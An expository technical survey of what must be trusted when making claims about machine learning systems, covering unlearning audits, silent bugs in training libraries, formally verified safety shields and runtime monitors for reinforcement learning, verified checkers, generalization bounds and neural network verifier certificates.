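Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a model, for instance when someone has withdrawn permission to use their data. The most direct method is to train a new model without those examples. Because this takes a lot of computation, some developers adjust the existing weights instead and argue that the result is close to what retraining would have produced.

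In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that no one can tell from a model's weights whether it has unlearned anything. Each training step usually depends on the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average.

Suppose a company keeps a log of its training run, and a customer, Alice, asks it to forget her record. The company could find every batch in the log that contains her record and substitute another batch that leads to nearly the same step. The altered log would describe a plausible way to reach the existing weights without Alice's data. If unlearning means having weights that training without her data could have produced, the company has met her request without changing the model. Researchers have carried out such substitutions on standard models and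 datasets.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm. A company can claim that it ran a particular procedure designed for outside inspection. Both the procedure and the evidence that the company ran it are then part of the TCB.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions of unlearning based on retraining as generally impossible to audit, and proposes a criterion for a model's outputs that auditors could test statistically. A company that adopts this criterion is making a claim about what the outputs reveal, not about which data the training used.

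### How often learning code is wrong without anyone noticing

A bug is silent if it produces wrong results without a crash or an error message. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, explain why such bugs last so long in learning code. A wrong gradient can stop a model from improving, but so can noisy data, an unsuitable model or rounding errors, which developers meet so often that they tend to blame them first. There is also no universal test for silent bugs because, as *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out, the correct result depends on the operation, its inputs and its context.

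The studies below found silent bugs in many parts of widely used software. Researchers can count only the bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so these studies do not show what share of learning programs are wrong.

One such part is the compiler in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 296 bug reports that PyTorch's developers had marked high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them, or 19 per cent, the compiler had silently produced a model that gave wrong outputs. One such bug stopped OLMo, a large language model, from converging during training. Five existing testing tools together detected only about a third of the known bugs in the researchers' benchmark. The researchers' own tool found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed or fixed.

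Many silent bugs are in the code around the model. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for checking PyTorch models before training, reports on two collections of real bugs. The tool could not have reached 6 of the 9 silent bugs in one collection or 15 of the 18 in the other. These bugs were in places such as the training loop, the code that supplies the data, and the software that spreads training over several processors. One program shuffled the inputs and their labels separately, so the model learned from mismatched pairs.

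*TTrace* (2025) describes 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two libraries for training on many processors at once. It also describes three new bugs that NVIDIA confirmed. A TCB entry for "the learner" therefore has to include all of this surrounding software.

Reinforcement learning adds mistakes of its own. Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, searched 761 bug reports and forum posts and identified 11 types of fault from 27 faulty programs. One type is failing to handle the end of an episode, as in the "finish" and "wait" example. In another case, a developer left out the random actions that a learner needs to discover better choices, and the only symptom was that the reward stayed low.

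Using an established library avoids only some of these errors. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) studied 2,787 posts, focusing on developers who rely on such libraries. These developers still chose unsuitable discount factors, trained for too few steps and designed rewards that did not cover everything the system might do.

Similar problems affect the reinforcement learning that companies use to improve language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists several that produce no warning. In one, the program trains the model on padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. In another, it treats a missing reward as zero.

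In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how much implementation matters. They gave five popular implementations of the same algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the same settings and trained each one five times on each of 56 Atari games. Three implementations beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15 per cent.

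Even the three better implementations differed significantly on nine games, partly because one of them allowed longer episodes than the others. When the researchers set the same episode limit for all three, the differences disappeared on three games. The researchers could not explain the differences on the other six.

A comparison like this shows that implementations disagree, but not which is correct. Here, the implementation with the longer episodes was the original. The researchers suspected serious bugs in the two weak implementations but focused on explaining the differences among the three better ones.

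They also used a different implementation to repeat an earlier study of which settings work best for another algorithm, and two of the study's three conclusions changed. Programs called "PPO" can behave very differently, so the TCB entry should give the library, version and settings, as it would for a compiler.

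## Checking each action so that the learner need not be trusted

A monitor can take the learner out of the TCB for claims about individual actions. Whoever builds the monitor must work out in advance which actions are safe, which requires a model of the environment.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh and colleagues construct a shield before the learner starts. For the hot-water tank, they proceed as follows:

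1. **Write a safety specification.** This states that something bad never happens. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.
2. **Model the environment.** The simplified model, called an abstraction, has a finite number of states and must allow everything the real tank can do. The tank holds 100 litres. It loses 0 to 1 litre per second and gains 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use, which the learner has to discover.
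3. **Solve a safety game.** The environment and the controller take turns. The environment picks any water level that the abstraction allows, and the controller opens or closes the valve. The controller loses if it ever breaks the specification. An algorithm finds every "winning" state, from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.
4. **Build the shield.** The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to another winning state. Every winning state has at least one such action, so the learner always has a legal move.

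The game ensures that the shield accounts for the later effects of an action. The tank's shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds. In that time 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, which would fill a tank holding 94 litres to its limit.

A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions at each step, and the learner picks one. A shield placed after the learner replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses. The second arrangement requires no changes to the learner and also works for a policy that has stopped learning.

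The shield's position affects which code belongs in the TCB. The proof for a shield placed before the learner assumes that the learner picks an action from the shield's list. A faulty learner might not, so its selection code has to be trusted unless another component rejects actions that are not on the list. The proof for a shield placed after the learner does not need this assumption, because every action passes through the shield before it reaches the valve.

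In one of the experiments, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It never crashed with a shield, which took two seconds to compute, but without one it was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

These results depend on the abstraction. If the tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and cause an overflow. The controller also wins the game if an observation contradicts the abstraction, so the shield allows every action after such an observation.

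### A car approaching a stop sign

Cars and aircraft move continuously, so a model with a finite number of states describes them poorly. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems in which software makes decisions at intervals and the physical world follows differential equations in between. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. A typical theorem has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

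It means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", "safe" holds however many times the controller acts ("ctrl") and the physical world responds ("plant").

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car at position *x* that must not pass a stop sign at position *m*. At least once every *ε* seconds, the controller chooses between braking at rate *b* and accelerating at rate *A*. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

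2*b*(*m* − *x*) ≥ *v*² + (*A* + *b*)(*Aε*² + 2*εv*),

where *v* is the car's speed. The condition comes from a simple requirement: after accelerating until the next decision, the car must still be able to stop in time. A car that brakes at rate *b* needs a distance of *v*²/2*b*, so it can stop if *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*). In *ε* seconds of acceleration, it reaches a speed of *v* + *Aε* and covers *vε* + *Aε*²/2. Putting these values into the stopping condition gives

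(*v* + *Aε*)² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x* − *vε* − *Aε*²/2),

which rearranges to the condition above.

Suppose the car brakes at 5 m/s², accelerates at 3 m/s², decides every 0.5 seconds and is travelling at 10 m/s. The right-hand side is 100 + 8 × (0.75 + 10) = 186. Dividing by 2*b* = 10 gives 18.6 m, so the car may accelerate only if the sign is at least that far away.

The motion confirms this. In half a second of acceleration, the car travels 5.375 m and reaches 11.5 m/s. It then needs 11.5²/10 = 13.225 m to stop, for a total of 18.6 m. A learner that chooses between the two actions can therefore use the accelerator in any way, and the car still stops at or before the line.

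Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 m/s². If the car starts accelerating exactly 18.6 m from the sign, it crosses the line at about 5.1 m/s and stops 3.3 m beyond it. The proof is still correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the car has on this road. If the engineers had assumed 4 m/s², the condition would have required 21.9 m.

### Checking the model while the system runs

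*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) adds a test of the model itself. Its method, justified speculative control, uses two monitors. The controller monitor tests whether the proved model allows a proposed action. The model monitor tests whether the last observed change could have followed from the last action under the model's equations. ModelPlex, a tool in KeYmaera X, derives both monitors from the model and proves them correct.

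At each step, the program first runs the model monitor. If the observed change fits the model, the learner may choose only from actions that pass the controller monitor. Otherwise, the learner may choose any action. The argument for this is that the restrictions came from the model, so no proof supports them once the model is wrong.

The safety theorem therefore covers only environments that behave as the model describes. Outside the model, the algorithm has no fallback action that is proven safe. Fulton and Platzer mention a known-safe fallback policy only as a way to extend the theorem to a policy extracted after learning.

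The model monitor can also detect a problem too late. On the wet road, the first half-second of braking slows the car from 11.5 to 9.5 m/s instead of to 9 m/s. When the monitor detects the difference, the car is about 8 m from the line and needs 11.3 m to stop. An earlier test of the brakes would have revealed the fault while the car still had room to stop.

Fulton and Platzer tested what happens when the model is slightly wrong. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, where one car follows another at a safe distance, they gave each step a 5 per cent chance of an unexpected 2-unit shift in the distance between the cars. After 100,000 training steps, the policy learned with monitors crashed from 5 of 12,848 starting states, compared with 10,561 for ordinary learning. The monitors still greatly reduced crashes, but they no longer guaranteed that none would occur.

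In a variant, when the learner was outside the model, it earned rewards for getting closer to states that the model described. With a 50 per cent chance of a shift, this reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34. Fulton and colleagues later judged that the variant works well for small, occasional errors but is "not a particularly principled approach".

### From a proof to a running monitor

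A correct formula does not guarantee a correct monitor, because a programmer could make a mistake in coding it, and computers round numbers that the proof treats as exact. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, describe an automatic pipeline that turns a proved model into machine code:

1. The user proves in KeYmaera X that the model is safe.
2. ModelPlex generates a "sandbox" program around the untrusted controller. The sandbox contains a controller monitor, a fallback action and a monitor for the physical environment.
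3. VeriPhy replaces each exact number with an interval of machine numbers that contains it. If rounding leaves it unclear whether an action passes the test, the sandbox can use the fallback, which the model always allows.
4. CakeML, the verified compiler, translates the result into machine code.

The example is a robot in a corridor. It may drive at any speed up to a maximum *V* if the nearest obstacle is at least *εV* away, which is the furthest the robot could travel before its next decision. Otherwise, it must stop. The generated controller monitor checks this condition and checks that the controller has not changed the measured distance. Without the second check, a faulty controller could make an unsafe speed look safe by overwriting the measurement with a larger number.

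When the controller monitor rejects an action, the sandbox stops the robot. The environment monitor tests whether the robot's measured movement is consistent with its maximum speed. If it isn't, the sandbox signals an error, and the engineers have to decide separately how the system should respond.

VeriPhy removes the hand-written monitor from the TCB, but it brings in tools of its own. Bohrer and colleagues list:

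- the cores of HOL4 and Isabelle, about 12,000 lines in total, and the translation of definitions between them;
- a hand-written parser for the proofs that KeYmaera X exports;
- the software that solves arithmetic problems in the proofs;
- the mechanism that keeps the untrusted controller out of the sandbox's memory.

Isabelle is only partly trusted, because it rechecks proofs from KeYmaera X. A false safety proof would be accepted only if the cores of both programs failed at once.

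### What the guarantee now depends on

Fulton and colleagues name three assumptions behind proofs of this kind. The first is that the system knows the positions of all relevant objects, at least within some margin of error. The second is that its designers know what every agent, including other drivers, might do in each state. The third is that the designers have equations accurate enough to predict the effects of those actions.

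Together with the machinery of the monitor, these assumptions replace the learner in the TCB. For the stop-sign car, the list looks like this:

| Trusted item | A failure that could carry the car past the sign |
|---|---|
| Environment model | The brakes slow the car by 4 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² |
| Sensing | The sign is 17 m away, but the car's measurement is 20 m |
| Monitor code | A coding error lets the car accelerate when the condition is false |
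| Timing | The monitor runs once a second instead of every half-second |
| Fallback | The fallback releases the accelerator but does not brake |
| Actuators | The brakes respond late or not at all |
| Separation | A bug in the learner overwrites the monitor's memory |
| Specification and proof tools | The theorem uses the wrong position for the line, or the prover accepts a false proof |

One of these items that is easy to overlook is *ε*, the model's limit on the time between checks. If the monitor ran once a second, a car that started accelerating 18.6 m from the line would travel 11.5 m and reach 13 m/s before the next check. It would then need 16.9 m to stop and have only 7.1 m left. Engineers therefore have to make sure the computer runs the monitor within every *ε*, even when the processor is busy.

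The safety of the fallback also depends on the model. Full braking is safe in the stop-sign model, which includes no car behind. A specification that also ruled out rear-end collisions would need a model of the following driver, and full braking might not satisfy that specification.

### Reducing trust in the environment model

A safety check can depend less on any single model by starting with a set of models. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner take only actions that are safe under every model still in the set. After each step, their algorithm discards any model that the observed change contradicts, so the restrictions loosen as the set shrinks.

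Suppose the engineers believe that the car's brakes deliver either 4 or 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car must at first keep to the stricter limit of 21.9 m. If it brakes once and slows at 5 m/s², the algorithm discards the 4 m/s² model, and 18.6 m is enough from then on. A second version of the algorithm prioritizes safe actions that can distinguish between the remaining models, such as tapping the brakes early.

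The safety theorem requires that one model in the starting set is accurate. If the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the first braking contradicts both models and leaves the set empty. The basic algorithm then allows every action, because no model remains to rule one out. We must therefore still trust that the starting set contains an accurate model, although this is a weaker assumption than before.

Fulton and Platzer provide a library of changes that engineers can make to a model, such as adding an unknown disturbance. Each change updates the controller and the safety proof as well. In a cruise-control simulation where an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration, their algorithm earned more reward than justified speculative control and had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204. The researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the experiment depended on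 that translation being correct, though they note that VeriPhy could remove the need to trust this step.

A list of separate models is impractical when an unknown quantity can take any value in a range. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove safety once for a family of models, and the shield fills in the values while the system runs. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point on a track of unknown slope. The shield begins with the steepest slope the designers consider possible. As the train takes measurements, the shield calculates tighter limits on the slope and lets the train brake later.

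Because measurements contain random errors, each new limit has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the designers accept a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong limit. A limit based on a single measurement then needs a margin of about 0.48 m/s². A limit based on the average of 25 independent measurements at the same place needs only about 0.10 m/s².

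The shield subtracts the risk of each new limit from a fixed safety budget and stops updating its limits when the budget runs out. Under the final theorem, the system therefore stays safe with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget. If the budget restarts with each episode, the risks add up. With a budget of one in ten million per episode, the total risk over 4,000 episodes is up to 0.04 per cent.

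The learner may decide which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use. A poor decision can make the shield too cautious but not unsafe, so the learner remains outside the TCB. To ensure this, the shield hides the measured values until the learner has decided and never uses the same measurement in two control cycles. Otherwise, the learner could take many measurements and keep only the one that permitted the most speed.

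The designers still have to trust the general form of the equations, the assumed distribution of measurement errors and the limit on how quickly the slope can change. The shielded systems had no crashes in any of Feng and colleagues' experiments. The simulated environments met these assumptions, so the result supports the theorem and its implementation but provides little evidence about whether a real railway would meet them.

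### Reducing trust in perception

A monitor needs data on where things are. When Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on the Atari game *Seaquest*, the learner received only images of the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen supply directly from the simulator. A real car has no such source for the position of a stop sign and has to estimate it from cameras or other sensors.

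If the error has a known limit, the proof can allow for it. If a car's distance measurements are wrong by at most 1 m, the car can require a reading of 19.6 m instead of 18.6 m. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues apply this idea to images in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They train an object detector to locate the things that matter for safety, and a monitor checks each action against the detected positions. If an action is unsafe, the program substitutes a random safe one. The learner still receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that the detector ignores.

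They compared this method with ordinary PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, in four simulated environments:

| Environment | Unsafe actions: PPO | Unsafe actions: with monitor | Final reward: PPO | Final reward: with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and avoiding symbols | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
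| Cleaning up messes | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The figures are medians over at least four runs. The last environment has a deliberate flaw in its rewards. Hitting an obstacle creates new messes, which the learner can earn points for cleaning up. The monitor rules out this strategy whatever reward it brings.

The safety theorem assumes that the detector never misplaces an object by more than a fixed distance. Hunt and colleagues consider this assumption mild but do not prove it. The detector is a neural network, which they trained on artificial pictures made by pasting one image of each object onto a background. The theorem guarantees that the *detected* positions are always safe. This guarantee extends to the actual positions only through the error limit, which does not cover objects that the detector misses completely.

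The method therefore replaces one trained model in the TCB, the policy, with another, the detector. This can still be an improvement, because the detector has a narrower task than the policy and engineers can test it before the system acts. But as Fulton and colleagues point out, it is difficult even to define correctness for a vision system in general. In a system that relies on cameras, the detector is probably the weakest part of the TCB.

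### The objection that a safe learner may be useless

A car that never moves will never pass a stop sign. Critics can fairly object that a monitor guarantees safety by giving up what the system was for, and some of the evidence supports them. When the cruise-control model was accurate, Fulton and Platzer's 2018 experiment produced these results after 100,000 training steps:

| Result from each starting state | With monitors | Without monitors |
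|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Lost the car in front | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed at a suitable distance | 473 | 72 |

The monitored policy did its job from fewer than 4 per cent of starting states. This was more than six times as often as the unmonitored policy, but mostly it avoided crashing by falling too far behind. (The researchers write that monitoring reduced the number of such cases, but their own table shows the opposite.)

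Two theorems partly address this concern. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far could then cause a violation. Hunt and colleagues prove that a learner that would converge to the best policy without their monitor converges to the best safe policy with it, so the monitor reduces reward only where safety requires it.

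Both results take the monitor's definition of safety as given. If the model is too pessimistic, the shield blocks actions that are actually harmless, and the "best safe policy" may perform poorly. Hunt and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the learner converges, so the TCB for a claim about performance still includes the learner.

Feng and colleagues' experiments show how much of the cost comes from pessimism. They compared learning without a shield, with a fixed shield that assumed the worst throughout, and with a shield that adapted to measurements. Higher scores are better:

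| Task | No shield: crashes in training | No shield: score | Fixed shield: score | Adaptive shield: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

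The robot has to cross a river without knowing where the bridge is. With the fixed shield, it never learned to cross, as the objection predicts. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge. On the three train tasks, however, even learning with the adaptive shield scored below unshielded learning.

Usefulness also depends on how the learner responds when a monitor overrules it. Fulton and colleagues found that penalising each attempt at an unsafe action, to discourage further attempts, reduced performance and did not steer the system away from unsafe states. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot could rank three actions for the shield to choose from. It found the best route without penalties, but settled for a worse one with them.

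## Checking the trained model instead of the training

A claim about the trained model itself needs no monitor. Developers can use any program to train the model and then check the result. This replaces the learner in the TCB with the checker and its assumptions.

### A perceptron with a verified checker

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, is a simple learner that sorts examples into two classes. Each example is a list of numbers *x* with a label *l* of +1 or −1. The trained model is a list of weights *w*. It classifies an example by multiplying each number by its weight, adding the results and taking the sign of the total, *w*·*x*. The learner goes through the examples repeatedly until it completes a full pass without a mistake. Whenever the model gets an example wrong, the learner adds *l* times *x* to *w*, which moves that example's total towards the right sign.

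In 2017, Murphy, Gray and Stewart, in *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, wrote this program in Rocq and proved a theorem with two parts:

- If some list of weights classifies every training example correctly, the program finds such a list after a finite number of passes.
- If the program returns a list of weights, those weights classify every training example correctly.

The first part took the most work. Suppose the weights start at zero. Let *u* be a correct list of weights, scaled to length 1, let *a* be the smallest value of *l*(*u*·*x*) among the examples, and let *R* be the length of the longest example. Each correction moves *w* by at least *a* in the direction of *u*, so after *k* corrections the length of *w* is at least *ak*. The learner corrects *w* only when *w*·*x* has the wrong sign or is zero, so each correction adds at most *R*² to the square of the length of *w*.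 Therefore *a*²*k*² ≤ *R*²*k*, so *k* is at most *R*²/*a*². With *R* = 1 and *a* = 0.1, the learner makes at most 100 corrections.

The second part follows from the rule for stopping and is enough for a checker. Murphy and colleagues therefore built a hybrid in which an ordinary C++ program learns the weights using fast floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. A verified program then makes one pass over the examples using exact fractions and lists any that the weights misclassify. A bug in the C++ program could make it run forever, but it could not make the checker accept wrong weights.

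They timed the programs on two sets of real data. One contains measurements of iris flowers, and the other contains sonar echoes from rocks and metal cylinders that stand in for mines.

| Program | Irises (150 examples, 4 passes) | Sonar (208 examples, 275,227 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Verified learner | 0.049 s | 95.4 hours |
| Verified learner, optimised | 0.027 s | 2.14 hours |
| C++ learner, exact fractions | 0.039 s | 6.56 hours |
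| C++ learner, floating-point | 0.021 s | 48.8 s |
| Verified check of the floating-point result | 0.027 s | 0.3 s |

On the sonar data, training and checking took 49 seconds in the hybrid, compared with more than two hours for the faster verified learner. But because of rounding errors, the C++ program's weights misclassified 2 of the 208 examples, so they failed the check. On randomly generated problems with 50 examples, the C++ program typically misclassified about 60 per cent of them. The check makes it unnecessary to trust the learner, but it doesn't provide correct weights when the learner fails.

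The optimised learner is also less thoroughly verified than the slow one. It replaces Rocq's fractions and lists with Haskell's, which then become part of the TCB.

### Accuracy bounds that hold for any learner

The perceptron's checker doesn't cover new examples, which are what most users care about. Statistical methods can extend a claim from the training data to new data, and for some claims this doesn't require trusting the learner.

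Suppose one model is chosen before anyone looks at a set of *n* examples, which are drawn independently from the same source that the model will face in use. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the model's accuracy on the examples exceeds its true accuracy by more than *ε* is at most exp(−2*ε*²*n*).

This does not apply directly to a trained model, because the learner chose it after seeing the examples and may have memorised them. The solution is to limit the chance that the examples are misleading about *any* model the learner could have chosen. If the weights take up *k* bits, there are at most 2^*k* possible models. The chance that the examples flatter at least one of them by more than *ε* is then at most 2^*k* · exp(−2*ε*²*n*). Setting this equal to a small probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives

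*ε* = √((*k* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*).

For *k* = 16,000 bits, *n* = 1,000,000 examples and *δ* = 0.01, the numerator is about 11,090 + 4.6, and *ε* is about 0.074. If the model scores 95 per cent on its training data, its true accuracy is at least 87.6 per cent unless the examples were misleading, which has a probability of at most 1 per cent.

The argument does not depend on how the learner works. It holds even if the learner is full of bugs or its programmer is trying to make a bad model look good. In at least 99 per cent of cases, no possible model's score on the examples exceeds its true score by more than 0.074, so the learner cannot return one that does. It can still return a bad model, but that model's score on the examples will also be low.

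Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved a bound of this kind in Rocq as part of a system called MLCert. For a model *h* from a finite class *H* and *m* independent examples, it is

P(E[*A*(*h*)] + *ε* < average of *A*(*h*) on the examples) ≤ |*H*| · exp(−2*ε*²*m*),

where *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, E[*A*(*h*)] is the true accuracy, and |*H*| is the number of models in the class. The theorem represents the learner as an unspecified function from training sets to weights and assumes nothing else about it. A second theorem covers accuracy on a separate test set. The factor |*H*| disappears from that bound because the choice of model did not depend on the test examples.

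Bagnall and Stewart used TensorFlow, an ordinary machine learning library, to train two small networks on the handwritten digits in extended MNIST, with 240,000 training images and 40,000 test images. Each bound in the table has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

| Network | Total size of weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in testing | Proved from training data | Proved from test data |
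|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit weights | 15,944 bits | 92.5% | 92.6% | at least 77% | at least 91% |
| 16-bit weights | 127,104 bits | 95.8% | 95.7% | at least 53% | at least 94% |

The 16-bit network is more accurate, but its bound from training data is much weaker because its class contains far more models. The bounds from test data are close to the measured accuracy and do not depend on the network's size, but they assume that the learner had no access to the test images. Without that assumption, the proved accuracy of the 2-bit network falls from 91 to 77 per cent.

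The bound from training data quickly becomes impractical as models grow. A network with a billion 16-bit weights would need about 550 billion independent examples to bring *ε* down to 0.1.

### What an accuracy bound still relies on

Bagnall and Stewart include a paragraph on their TCB. Their axioms include two textbook results about probability distributions, Pinsker's inequality and Gibbs' inequality, as well as assumptions about vectors and floating-point numbers. They also trust Rocq's proof checker and its tool for turning definitions into executable code.

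The measured accuracy must also be trusted. In the experiments, a small unverified program fed the images to the network and counted the correct answers, and a Python script averaged the counts. If either made an error, the theorem would still be true, but the 77 per cent figure could be wrong.

Two further assumptions concern how people collected the data and chose the class of models.

**The examples must be independent and come from the right source.** A hospital with 100 scans from each of 1,000 patients does not have 100,000 independent examples, because scans of the same patient resemble one another. Bagnall and Stewart also warn that the guarantee does not protect against an attacker who tampers with the training data, or against a change in the kind of examples the model receives after deployment.

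**The developers fixed the class of models in advance.** If they tried several network designs and kept the best, they should calculate the bound for a class that includes every design they might have chosen. With a record of those designs, this is a small correction. For 1,000 designs of 16,000 bits each, it adds only ln 1,000, or about 7, to a numerator of about 11,095 in the formula for *ε*. Without a record, an outsider can't calculate the correct bound.

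Counting bits is also a crude way to measure a class of models, because it treats two almost identical models as separate risks. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well the class can fit random noise, since a class that fits noise well can also memorise its training data. Each example is randomly assigned +1 or −1, and the complexity is how closely the best-matching model in the class fits these signs, averaged over all possible assignments.

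Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved the standard bound in Lean. Let *D* be the largest gap, for any model in the class, between its average output on *n* examples and its average on the whole source. If all outputs lie between −*b* and *b*, and *C* is the Rademacher complexity, then

P(*D* ≥ 2*C* + *ε*) ≤ exp(−*ε*²*n* / 2*b*²).

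Because *D* covers every model in the class, this bound also requires no trust in the learner. The class can be infinite if the outputs change continuously with the weights and the class meets some technical conditions.

Sonoda and colleagues also proved a limit on *C* for linear models, which output *w*·*x*. If every allowed weight vector has length at most *W* and every example has length at most *X*, *C* is at most *XW*/√*n*. With *X* = *W* = 1, a million examples and *δ* = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.005, however many weights the model has. This gap is in the average output, so a claim about error rates needs a further step. Someone still has to choose *W* before training and then use a simple calculation to check that the trained weights respect it.

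Sonoda and colleagues consider MLCert's restriction to finite classes too narrow for modern theory. Bagnall and Stewart point out that any model stored in fixed-width numbers belongs to a finite class. Both points are fair. A finite class makes the proof easier but can make the bound too weak to use.

### Proving a claim about every input in a region

A model that is right 99 per cent of the time could still be wrong when it matters most. Neural network verifiers address this by checking whether a claim holds for every input in a region.

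The oldest benchmark for these tools is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes one property that ACAS Xu's engineers wrote down, which is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

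If a verifier finds an input that breaks the property, anyone can run the network on that input and see the failure. If the verifier reports that no such input exists, the user has to trust that result, so the verifier is in the TCB. This is a serious weakness because verifiers are complicated programs, many round their calculations, and even the best occasionally give wrong answers. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers it close to infeasible to verify a mature verifier directly. Researchers have instead made verifiers produce proofs that a simpler program can check, much as in proof-carrying code.

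Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. A network has three inputs, *i*₁, *i*₂ and *i*₃, each between 0 and 1. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first neuron computes *f*₁ = ReLU(*i*₁ − *i*₂), the second computes *f*₂ = ReLU(2*i*₂ + *i*₃), and the output is *o* = *f*₂ − *f*₁. The claim is that *o* is always greater than −2. A verifier can prove it by splitting the problem into two cases:

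- **The first neuron outputs 0.** Then *o* = *f*₂, which is never negative.
- **The first neuron passes on its input.** Then *f*₁ = *i*₁ − *i*₂, and the network's equations combine to give *o* − *f*₂ + *i*₁ − *i*₂ = 0. If *o* were −2 or less, the left-hand side would be at most −2 − 0 + 1 − 0 = −1, so it could not equal 0.

The certificate for each case is a list of multipliers, one for each of the network's equations. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results and confirms that the sum is a contradiction. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution.

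Marabou, a widely used verifier, produces its proofs in this way. Each proof is a tree in which every branching point splits the problem on one neuron and every leaf carries a list of multipliers. Splitting on all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, so Marabou first works out tighter limits on what each neuron can output. Each of these limits is called a lemma and needs its own certificate.

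### Who checks the checker

The first checker for Marabou's proofs was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. It is written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a prover. They proved that when the core of the checker accepts a list of multipliers, the conditions have no solution. A complete proof must also show that the checker handles the whole tree correctly, for example that the cases cover every possibility. They proved several results towards this and left the rest for later, so some of the checker's code still has to be trusted.

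Isac and colleagues report that this checker does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. Their own verifier, PICID, combines Marabou with a separate logic solver and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format. An existing program, Carcara, checks the proofs. Nobody has verified Carcara, but it uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than PICID. Isabelle can also reconstruct Alethe proofs, which would remove Carcara from the TCB.

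The table shows PICID's results on 16 processor cores, with Carcara running on one.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Properties PICID reported as true | Complete proofs that passed | Average time to verify | Average time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 300 | 110 | 98 | 618 s | 1,014 s |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 64–198 | 10 | 6 | 158 s | 71 s |
| SafeNLP (text) | 128 | 263 | 216 | 124 s | 244 s |
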